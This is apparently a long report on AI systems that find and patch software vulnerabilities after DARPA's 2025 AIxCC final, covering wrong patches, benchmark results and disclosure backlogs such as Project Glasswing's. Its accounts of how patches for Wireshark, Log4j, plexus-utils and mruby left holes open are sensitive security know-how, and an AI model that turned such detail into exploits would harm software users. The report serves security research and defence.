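Curl's lead developer wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the curl flaws were "rather straight forward". He thought many commercial tools could find them by late 2025, though he had not looked closely at the other projects. But he was judging how easily a tool could notice the flaws, while the contest required an input that triggered them. The systems of 2025 could not trigger the two null-pointer flaws, even though those flaws were easy to notice.

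He suspected that the hard part was picking out the seeded flaws from everything else a tool might report, since one commercial product had recently listed over 600 potential issues in curl. Requiring a PoV removed most of that noise, but it also excluded flaws like these two.

### Flaws that hid behind other flaws

The other flaws that nobody found were in Java, and Zhang and colleagues trace the misses to one harness for PDFBox, a library that reads PDF files. Of the six seeded flaws that could be reached through this harness, four made the program run too long and two made it use too much memory.

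A crash report shows where the program failed, but a timeout report shows little more than that time ran out, so the systems tended to treat several timeout flaws as the same one. One of the slow paths was also easy to reach, and once the fuzzer had found it, inputs kept getting stuck there and never reached the deeper flaws.

A person would probably fix the first flaw in a private copy and keep searching. The systems could already write and test patches, but none was built to patch a flaw and then continue the search. The obstacle was their design, and a better language model would not necessarily have removed it.

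Repair failed in similar places. Seven of the Java flaws went unpatched by both the contest systems and the two coding agents, and four of these were endless loops. Repair programs rely heavily on the crash report to locate the mistake, but the report for an endless loop contains very little useful information. One of the seven was a search pattern that took extremely long to run on certain text, and fixing it required working out the pattern's worst case.

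The contest systems patched 16 flaws that neither coding agent could repair correctly, but failed on nine that at least one agent could. In one Wireshark case, Atlantis failed even though it included the agent that later succeeded in the laboratory. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw so that it could handle dozens of challenges at once, and building Wireshark took most of that time.

The systems used models available in mid-2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Zhang and colleagues report a jump in ability in early 2026, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Newer models may therefore be able to handle the flaws that the models in the final could not reason through. Full disks and badly chosen time limits will still stop any system unless its model also detects and corrects them.

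### What the final left untested

The final used only projects that somebody had already prepared for this kind of analysis. Besides the harnesses, DARPA supplied standard tools for building and running each project. Much software has no harness, and Zhang and colleagues list writing harnesses and handling unfamiliar build systems among the tasks for a future contest. The 86% figure therefore applies to flaws that a ready-made test program can reach in well-maintained C and Java code, not to all flaws.

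No system had to build a working exploit, so PoV counts can overstate what an attacker could do. Mechanical Phish's crash count did the same in 2016, because the system found many crashes that it did not exploit. A PoV for a seeded flaw that would only have made a program hang scored the same as one for a flaw that would have let an attacker run commands.

DARPA's count of 43 patched flaws includes each flaw for which at least one team's patch built correctly, passed the functional tests and stopped the known PoVs. Opponents did not study the patches to find ways around them, and maintainers did not have to agree that they were the right changes.

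The final also didn't require anyone to install the patches. At the awards ceremony, Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of the US health department, said that patching a vulnerability in health care can take an average of 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. CyberScoop quotes him explaining that hospitals "don't get to reboot," must run around the clock and depend on specialized old devices.

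## Do automatic patches really fix the flaw?

DARPA used automatic checks to count 43 patched flaws in the 2025 final. When a maintainer reads every patch, a wrong one wastes some of the maintainer's time. But if a repair system sends patches straight to all the machines that run the software, nobody reviews them to catch the mistake. The safety of unattended installation therefore depends on how often a patch that passes the checks is wrong.

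### What the automatic checks cover

Most repair systems check that the patched program builds, passes the project's own tests, and no longer crashes on the known PoV. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) is typical in that it stops at the first patch that passes all three checks, even if that patch is bad.

Here are two bad patches for `read_name`, the function that copies a message into a 16-byte space:

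```c
    char name[256];            /* patch A: a larger space */

    if (n > 10) return -1;     /* patch B: a tighter limit */
```

Patch A stops the 200-byte PoV, but a 300-byte message still causes an overflow. Patch B prevents the overflow, but the server now rejects 11-letter names such as Christopher. Both patches build, stop the PoV, and pass the project's tests, unless those tests already include a very long message or an 11-letter name. Each is a semantically incorrect patch, meaning one that passes every automatic check but either does not properly fix the flaw or changes the program's intended behavior.

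These mistakes have different consequences for a defender. Users soon complain about a server that rejects their names, and its owner can go back to the old version, much as Mechanical Phish withdrew 17 of its patches in 2016. Patch A prompts no such complaints, so the owner believes the flaw is gone, while the published change shows attackers where to look. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that 10.3% of the model-written patches it tested kept the program working but left it insecure, and rated these the greatest risk in deployment. That ranking seems right for a single server, but a patch that breaks all of a hospital's devices at once could do more harm than the flaw.

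### The 2025 hand review

A laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence because experts read the patches that had passed the automatic checks. The test ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Atlantis's MultiRetrieval, on the 63 seeded flaws. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but the experts rejected its patches for 20 of them (38%). MultiRetrieval's patches passed for 57 flaws, and the experts rejected its patches for 26 of them (46%). MultiRetrieval therefore did better on the automatic checks but repaired fewer flaws, 31 against Claude Code's 33.

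People get security patches wrong too. *Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier count in which about 12% were defective; 7% did not fully fix the flaw, and 5% introduced a new one. The agents' error rates were three to four times as high, though the comparison is rough because the flaws were different and human patches have usually been through some review.

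Many of the agents' mistakes came from patching where the program crashed instead of where it went wrong. When a program looped endlessly, they often capped the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Mongoose, a networking library, combines its source files into one large file. The crash reports listed only the original files, so the agents patched those and missed the combined one.

Other patches stopped the crash but damaged something else, and no project test caught the damage. One for libavif, an image library, produced wrong colors along edges because it mishandled the neighboring pixels that each pixel's conversion depends on. A patch for an archive library rewrote the links inside archives when it should only have checked them. In shadowsocks, where the right repair was a simple boundary check, one patch contained an extra `break` statement that made part of the encoding code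 unreachable.

### Accuracy by contest team

The table gives the accuracy of each team's patches, according to the contest's own records, and what else each system did with a patch besides building it before submission. Every system except 42-b3yond-6ug's also ran the project's tests.

| Team | Counted patches | Accurate | PoVs run before submission | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | Up to 20 per flaw | Model as judge, 5 minutes of fuzzing |
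| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% | All | Model as judge |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% | Up to 15 per sanitizer | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% | All | None |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% | One | None |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% | All | None |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% | Up to 5 | Model as judge and 25 seconds of fuzzing, for unproven patches only |

Across all seven teams, 99 of 202 counted patches were accurate, or about half.

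Zhang and colleagues doubt that Shellphish had solved the problem. They attribute its perfect record to strict filtering, including the fuzzing, and to which flaws it happened to patch. Eleven patches is also a very small sample, since a system that was right 80% of the time would get all 11 right about once in 12 tries.

At the other end, the wrong patches from Fuzzing Brain and Theori came mostly in bursts, probably because their systems generated many patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. Theori's RoboDuck already ran every PoV it had, so more testing of that kind would not have helped much. The three teams that submitted patches without a PoV were also the three least accurate. That could be a coincidence, given the bursts and the fact that Lacrosse submitted only three patches, but it is what one would expect if a PoV is the main evidence that a repair is in the right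 place.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the better contest systems were much more reliable than the two coding agents, since Atlantis and Buttercup had error rates of 16% and 21% and the agents had rates of 38% and 46%. This comparison favors the contest systems too much, because experts read the agents' patches while the contest relied on automatic checks alone. Under those checks, a patch that gave an image the wrong edge colors could count as accurate. The same difference in standards affects the count of 16 flaws that contest systems repaired and the agents did not.

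### The 2026 retest

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the laboratory test that February with ten combinations of newer models and agents. The models were two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, two of OpenAI's GPT Codex, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each combination ran once on each of the 63 flaws, with up to three attempts per run, and the team reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand.

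The best combinations of model and agent software correctly repaired about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in 2025. The real improvement is probably larger, because the 2025 figure pooled three runs. Changing the model made more difference than changing the agent software, and the clearest improvement was from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

About 20% of the passing patches from the best combination were still wrong. If it repaired 45 flaws correctly, roughly 11 more of its patches must have passed the automatic checks despite being wrong. For the weakest combination, the share was about 40%, no better than in 2025.

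The team found 145 semantically incorrect patches across 34 of the flaws and sorted them by type, giving some patches more than one label. The effects in the last column follow from the team's descriptions.

| Mistake | Count | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behavior | 55 | Function broken |
| Treated the symptom, not the cause | 38 | Hole may stay open |
| Guard too weak or incomplete | 28 | Hole stays open |
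| Relied on the wrong function or data type | 15 | Hole stays open |
| Chose the wrong kind of defense | 15 | Hole may stay open |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | Unclear |

Broken functionality is the most common single mistake, but at least 86 of the 145 wrong patches have a label suggesting that the vulnerability remains, since at most 59 could have only the labels "broke behavior" or "reviewers disagreed."

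Many agents' patches for a flaw seeded in Wireshark left it exploitable. A network packet often contains a field stating its length, which the sender fills in, so a 60-byte packet can be labeled as 6,000 bytes long. Wireshark's `tvb_reported_length` function returns this stated length, and the flaw was that the program used it to size an operation on a buffer. These agents added a check but kept using the same function, so an attacker still controlled the length used in the check. Such a patch can stop the packet in the PoV but let a different one through. The correct repair needs a length that the program has verified itself. The crash report doesn't explain the difference between the two lengths, so an agent has to know it or work it out from the rest of the code.

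Log4j, a Java library that writes log messages, can replace certain text in a message with an object that it looks up, possibly on another machine. An attacker who can get text into the log can therefore point the library at their own server. Many agents patched this by allowing lookups only over an approved list of protocols. Team Atlanta judged that the correct fix was to disable these lookups entirely, since an approved protocol may still lead to something the attacker controls.

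Here the right repair was to remove a feature, which would usually be a mistake. An agent that tries hard to preserve everything a program does will keep the lookups, but deleting whatever is dangerous would break other programs. To choose correctly, the agent needs to know something about what the feature is for and who needs it.

### Newer models and stricter tests

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested later models on larger collections of real flaws and used automatic checks that go beyond a single PoV.

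In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) tested AI models' patches for 112 past bugs from 84 projects. When developers fix a bug, they often add tests for how the repaired code should behave, and the researchers ran those tests on the patches. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the known crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. About a third of its patches that stopped the crash failed those tests, compared with 44% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.0. The tests each project had before the fix were almost useless for telling good patches from bad, because about 95% of each model's patches passed them.

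One example is a flaw in `range()`, a function in the programming language PHP that builds a list of values between two endpoints. The function crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. A patch that raises an error unless both endpoints are text stops the crash and passes all the old tests. But it also rejects a number paired with a digit written as text, which PHP is supposed to accept.

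Some patches that failed the developers' tests may have been reasonable alternatives. If the maintainer of `read_name` wanted long names cut off, their test would fail a patch that returned an error instead, even though both repairs are secure. The one-third figure is therefore closer to the share of patches a maintainer would want changed than to the share that are dangerous.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested patches for security and function separately, using 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. To test security, they used fuzzing to produce more crashing inputs for each flaw. To test function, they ran each patched program and a correctly repaired version on ordinary inputs and compared the outputs. The table divides the results by these tests. Its middle columns show patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later test. Some of the patches that left the flaw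 open also broke function.

| System | Stopped the known crash | Hole still open | Hole closed, function broken | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 15.5% | 22.5% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 22.1% | 18.8% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 21.1% | 22.5% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 14.1% | 15.5% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 6.6% | 10.3% | 29.6% |

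The three contest systems also ran on the newer models, and Atlantis had a larger budget than the others, but all three did worse than the best general agents. Shen and colleagues attribute Atlantis's result partly to a design that made up for weaknesses in older models and now limits stronger ones. For example, one of its repair agents can change only a single function. Buttercup failed to find the relevant code on 23.5% of the tasks and so produced no patch, and RoboDuck could end a run when a patch failed to apply. These results are further reason to doubt that the contest systems were twice as reliable as general agents.

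RoboDuck fixed the fewest flaws, partly because it can give up when the model's confidence is low. But 64% of its patches that stopped the crash also passed every other check, a slightly higher share than for any other system tested. That share matters more than the number of flaws fixed when patches are installed without human review, because a person can still work on a flaw that has no patch.

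The 59% is not a typical success rate, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report. They also moved the flaws into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code, because they had found that about a quarter of agents' patches for well-known flaws closely matched the developers' published fixes. Le and colleagues did not alter their historical bugs this way, so memorized fixes may have helped the models they tested. In Shen and colleagues' tests, raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

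A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows how a patch can leave a program open to both bad memory reads and wrong answers. The mruby compiler is supposed to pack a function call's arguments into a list when there are 15 or more. A wrong number in the compiler left one kind of call unpacked, and the program crashed later when it treated an ordinary value as a list. The developers corrected the number, whereas an agent added a check at the point of the crash. With the agent's patch, similar calls elsewhere still made the program read memory it shouldn't. If the first argument was a list, the program used the wrong arguments and gave a wrong answer without reporting an error.

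### Catching the wrong patches

One remedy is to produce several patches and choose among them. In its retest, Team Atlanta gave a model all the passing patches for a flaw, drawn from three to ten agents, and asked it to pick the best with no other information. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, the model's choices were correct more often than the patches of any single agent in the group, except with seven or eight candidates, when the best agent did equally well. Three candidates worked best on average. One trial with eight got one more patch right, at nearly three times the cost.

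The team's explanation is that bad patches are easier to recognize beside good ones, since they tend to add redundant checks or change unrelated code. Atlantis couldn't make this comparison in the 2025 final because it stopped as soon as one of its agents had a passing patch. But choosing among patches can't help when all of them are wrong, and agents often make the same mistake, as many did with Wireshark and Log4j.

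Another remedy is to fuzz the program again after patching it, to find holes the patch left open. Shellphish's five minutes may have been too short for some flaws, but the method can work well. In Shen and colleagues' work, ten minutes of fuzzing that started from the known crash and stayed close to its path found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four for ordinary fuzzing in the same time. Running such inputs against patch A for `read_name` would probably show at once that the patch is inadequate.

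A more demanding test has an attacker target each patch, as rivals could in 2016. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent repairs a flaw and another tries to exploit the repaired program. The next patch must then block any exploit that works. They tested the system on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the original proof of vulnerability (PoV).

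They then scored the final patches with attacks that neither agent had seen. The system's patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fix blocks, a modest gain over the 78.1% blocked by Claude Code's patches when it worked without an attacker, but about 15% still got through. The gain was larger for attacks that still worked after the official fix, where the system's patches blocked 62.5% and Claude Code's blocked 42.1%.

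The official fixes had gaps because people also repair only the attack they have been shown. Plexus-utils, a Java library, unpacks archives, and a crafted file name could make it write outside the target folder. A 2016 fix required each file's full path to begin with the folder's path. But `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` begins with `/tmp/x/target`, so an attacker could still write to a neighboring folder whose name started with the target folder's name. More than nine years later, the project closed this gap by comparing against the folder's path with a slash at the end.

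Attacking a patched program doesn't show whether the patch broke its normal functions. Shen and colleagues caught much of this damage by comparing the patched program's outputs with those of a correctly repaired version. Inspection confirmed that all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison were wrong. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every test still left the cause of the flaw partly unfixed. A defender facing a new flaw has no correct repair to use and can only compare the patched program with the old one. That would expose patch B, because Christopher got a greeting from the old program and no longer does. It would work poorly for mruby, because the old program already gave wrong answers that a correct patch has to change.

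## The same methods on real projects, 2025–2026

Neither contest required a maintainer to accept a patch. After the 2025 final, the finalists, and then much larger companies, began reporting machine-found flaws to the maintainers of real projects. The reports accumulated much faster than the fixes.

### Reporting the real flaws from the final

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation group that had advised the contest's organizers, asked the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) to handle the real flaws the systems had found. OSTIF chose the security firm Ada Logics to check each one before any maintainer heard about it. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues, which is close to the 25 zero-days in the main academic study of the contest and well above DARPA's early count of 18.

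A real bug was not always a security problem for the project. The maintainers of Apache POI, the Java library for Office files, warn users to expect any kind of exception when the library processes a document, so they don't treat an input that only causes an exception as a vulnerability. The contest had rewarded systems for triggering faults, so their developers had little reason to account for such warnings. Woeste suggests that systems check their findings against a project's documentation before reporting them.

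Some projects had fixed their bugs before Ada Logics reported them. Woeste says this was probably because the contest teams had already sent their harnesses to the projects, and fuzzing with those harnesses found the same bugs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already found another of the flaws, but the project had not yet fixed it. Checking by hand spared maintainers false reports, but it took long enough for other tools to find some of the same flaws. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 led to a fix.

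### Getting the systems to run outside the contest

The contest rules required every team that accepted prize money to publish its system's code, according to the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). All seven finalists did. More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams."

The main obstacle was that every system depended on the contest's own Microsoft Azure cloud setup, which the organizers had shut down. Atlantis, the winner, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage, and it added Azure machines as it ran. Each team had also built its own budget tracking for language models and its own environment for testing patches, so nobody could connect Atlantis's fuzzer to Buttercup's patching program without rewriting one of them.

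"Unusable" is a little strong. The researchers' own survey showed that three teams had released versions that run without the contest cloud, and a fourth had published instructions for running its system that way. The researchers, some of them from Team Atlanta, were also proposing their own solution. Still, the best system in the contest was among those that nobody else could run.

Their solution, OSS-CRS, runs the systems on a single machine in containers, isolated packages that hold a program and everything it needs. The user writes one file that names the systems to run and limits each one's processor cores, memory and spending on language models. The systems share inputs, PoVs and patches through a common folder, so one can fix a crash that another found. OSS-CRS accepts any of the more than 1,000 projects already prepared for OSS-Fuzz. A project without a harness still needs one, as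 in the final.

Chin and colleagues moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding programs to OSS-CRS. This took about one day for the Java program, three days for the program that handles several languages, and more than four days for the C program. They left out some parts, including symbolic execution, which had produced only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

They then searched eight projects for 24 hours each, with 16 processor cores and at most $50 in model fees per project, or $400 in total. They found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. The researchers read every machine-written patch before sending it. By the time of publication, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded about the other six.

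Team Atlanta later used OSS-CRS to bring its total to 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. Woeste reports that maintainers had fixed nine of the 25 and were working on fixes for eight more.

### What the finalists found next

After the final, DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems to find and fix flaws in important software. Jeff Diecks, who led OpenSSF's work on the contest, said on the podcast that DARPA wanted to get the research into practical use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how each team dealt with maintainers. When the scheme ended in March 2026, about seven months after the awards ceremony, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite.

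DARPA paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million. Paying the full sum would have required all seven teams to reach their $200,000 limits. Cybersecurity Dive also mentions a limit of $10,000 per project, which is hard to reconcile with the payout because $830,000 would then require at least 83 awards. Several teams may have earned awards for the same project, or the limit may have applied to each vulnerability, since $830,000 is exactly $10,000 for each of the 83 vulnerabilities. The account does not report how many of them the projects had patched.

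In the final, only 23% of the patches from the fourth-placed team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, were accurate. According to Woeste, the team has since used its system, FuzzingBrain, to find 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. This is a good record for the reports, but it doesn't show that the system's patches have improved, because the 36 include every flaw that a project patched, whoever wrote the change. 42-b3yond-6ug, which lost most of its patch points in the final because of a bug, has found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other projects.

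The finalists have made slower progress with companies that run power, water and other critical infrastructure. Theori researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Work with other companies was delayed before any search for flaws began, because some didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others wanted help but could not get permission.

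Trail of Bits had more success working with the US health department to search medical devices for vulnerabilities. It had to build an entirely new system because device software usually comes in compiled form, as did all the programs in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge.

### What makes a machine-written patch welcome

Maintainers complain about false bug reports, and also about accurate ones that leave them to write the fix. Chin and colleagues cite the curl project, which closed its bug bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. They also cite the maintainers of FFmpeg, a video-processing library, who criticized Google for reporting valid bugs without patches and called the reports "CVE slop" (a CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities).

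But some maintainers thought the contest teams were too aggressive when the teams introduced themselves with a pull request, a change submitted for merging. The teams and OpenSSF concluded that it would be more polite to first open an issue explaining the flaw and how the system found it, with a patch attached. According to OpenSSF, the maintainers of CUPS, a printing system, gave FuzzingBrain's team very good feedback. The team had reported bugs, sent patches, and extended the project's harnesses, which would help the maintainers find later bugs themselves.

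Trail of Bits went further in June 2026 with Patch the Planet, a project run with OpenAI. Trail of Bits assigned dozens of engineers to work with maintainers, using GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that they found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in the first week. They publicly submitted 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues. Maintainers merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. These counts exclude the engineers' private reports.

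Many of the 37 merged changes added tests, automatic security scans or features that maintainers had wanted for some time, rather than repairing vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions may not have been bug fixes. The additional work probably made maintainers more receptive, since they have more reason to read patches from someone who also helps with a project's routine work.

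People made the quickest repairs. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Maintainers can work quickly when they get a few clear reports that somebody has already checked. The difficulty is providing that much expert help to thousands of projects.

Trail of Bits thinks that finding bugs has become easy, and that the hard work is now confirming them, judging their severity, writing an acceptable patch and coordinating disclosure. It says that even simple AI tools can remove most duplicate reports. False alarms and exaggerated severity are harder to deal with, because models tend to rate everything as critical unless someone tells them what the project considers serious. Written security guidance from the maintainers of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography libraries, sharply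 reduced false positives there.

To address the complaint about reports without patches, Google began attaching patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports in July 2026 (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, it passes the crash details and relevant code to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. CodeMender looks for the cause and drafts a patch, and the system runs the usual automatic checks on it. Google withholds the patch if the project restricts AI-written code, and projects can opt out at any time.

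Google engineers also read each patch before it goes out, but Kilian and Ingram call this a temporary measure for the trial phase. Ending this review would be risky, because at least a fifth of the patches that passed similar checks in Team Atlanta's 2026 tests were wrong. Maintainers would have to catch such mistakes themselves. Google's announcement doesn't give the number of patches sent or accepted.

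### Project Glasswing's backlog

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It gave selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes the results. The table shows its counts for findings made between November 1, 2025 and November 2, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

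| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Total reported, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by the projects | 629 |

The largest backlog is at the start of the process, where about 28,000 candidates have neither had an outside review nor gone to a maintainer. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and says it and its partners have also confirmed many bugs they have not had the capacity to report.

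A second backlog forms at the projects, which had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the 629 patches may not even have been available for users to download. The dashboard describes them as released fixes, but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a flaw as patched once a change is in the project's code.

According to an earlier copy of the dashboard, preserved in a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities by May 22 and projects had patched 97. Over the next 23 weeks or so, the totals grew by about 150 reports and 23 patches a week. At that rate, projects would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. Some of the unreviewed reports are probably false alarms, so projects won't need to patch all of them.

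The two sets of figures also give an upper bound on how quickly projects patched the flaws reported early. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. That share could be lower if Anthropic has since withdrawn many of the early reports.

By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and several were severely short of capacity, according to an Anthropic update quoted by longform.social.

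### VulnCheck's criticism

The security company VulnCheck judged the project much more harshly in November. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity compared the 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, and called the result "a staggering failure." Between September 8 and November 2, the number of findings grew by 11,813 and the number marked fixed grew by 15.

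The ledger lists 7,349 findings, most of them only as coded fingerprints that let outsiders check the details once Anthropic publishes them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
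| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, points out that Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws and that the 217 are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed," so Anthropic is partly to blame for the confusion. Garrity himself had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes he reported. Comparing fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair to maintainers, who have never seen most of them.

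Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own, and records flaws already known to others separately. Garrity therefore seems to have misread the sudden rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while they waited.

Anthropic's explanation is a weak defense, because many of the duplicates had already gone to maintainers. In October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, according to Poireault, but the November dashboard shows 3,225. The difference is probably duplicates and withdrawn findings that were removed from the count. If so, around a third of the reports sent without review were repeats or mistakes. Several 2025 finalists had the same trouble telling crashes apart, but in the competition it only lowered their scores.

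Garrity also doubted Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of findings prove to be real. The figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes bugs that were already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It therefore measures how often the models find real bugs, not how often a maintainer gets something worth patching.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as KIberblick notes, ended its post by advertising its products. Its main complaint is still right by Anthropic's own numbers, since reports have been arriving more than six times as fast as patches.

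### What the reports were like for curl

According to KIberblick, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in May 2026 that hours of checking had reduced five supposedly confirmed findings from the AI model Mythos to one low-severity vulnerability.

Curl later received 45 reports from Anthropic. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) reports results for the 34 in Garrity's analysis: 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and the project was still assessing nine. VulnCheck traces these reports to OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic opened in October for projects willing to receive findings no person has reviewed. The 94.2% therefore doesn't apply to them, but they show how much work the outside firms would otherwise have done. Curl's code has also had years of close attention, so results on other projects may well be better.

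Anthropic started OSS Scanner because it could not check its findings fast enough. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity." The service gets reports to projects sooner by moving the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

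Exaggerated severity ratings add to maintainers' work because they have to look at anything marked critical first. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. On October 26, curl responded to an "avalanche" of reports from all sources by ending private reporting of low- and medium-severity flaws and asking people to post them publicly as ordinary issues. The change saves maintainers work on these flaws but lets attackers read about them before curl has a fix.

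Stenberg thinks the tools have some use. DIGIT reports that he has credited Anthropic with finding a significant curl vulnerability, which the project fixed in October.

### Fix rates compared

| Effort | Time covered | Found | Confirmed or accepted | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days from the 2025 final | 143-hour contest, then months of checking | 27 | 27, by Ada Logics | No figure |
| DARPA's follow-up | About 7 months | 83 | No figure | No figure |
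| Team Atlanta with OSS-CRS | 24 hours of searching per project in the first test | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| FuzzingBrain | Since the final | 62 | 43 | 36 |
| Patch the Planet, public work | First week | 64 pull requests, 51 issues | 37 pull requests merged | 19 issues closed with a fix |
| OSS-Fuzz patches | Since July 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Glasswing, open-source part | One year | 37,966 candidates, 5,087 reported | 3,635 acknowledged | 629 |

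Projects patched 58% of the flaws FuzzingBrain found and 12% of those Anthropic reported. FuzzingBrain's team found an average of two or three flaws per project, while Anthropic sent each project more than seven. Fewer reports are easier to handle, and the CUPS maintainers thought well of the team, which suggests that its patches and harnesses helped too. But many of Anthropic's reports were still recent in November, so projects had had less time to patch them, and the finalists' figures come from organizations that promote their work. Anthropic's reports also led to 17 times as many patches as FuzzingBrain's, so reporting can do a lot of good even when the patch rate is low.

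None of these efforts has gone from finding a flaw to releasing a fix without people. Team Atlanta, Google and Trail of Bits all had their own staff check the work before maintainers saw it. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, says OpenSSF will help check reports and patches in the same way, and cites Team Atlanta's findings on wrong patches as the reason to keep a person involved. This helps maintainers, but the reports and patches then have to wait for the checkers, as happened at Anthropic.

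### Anthropic shortens its deadlines

Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Poireault's article on VulnCheck's criticism appeared on November 11. Its nearest later statement, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), came out five days after the article and doesn't mention VulnCheck. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix a high- or critical-severity flaw before it publishes the details, and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90 days. Maintainers who had already missed the 90-day limit on serious flaws got another 30 days.

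The old limit was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same bug within a few months. Anthropic now sees more cases where somebody does, and argues that models can also help write the fixes. If an attacker's model can find the flaw anyway, keeping it secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to. The early fixes after the 2025 final are consistent with this, since fuzzing found some of the bugs involved again before Ada Logics had finished checking them.

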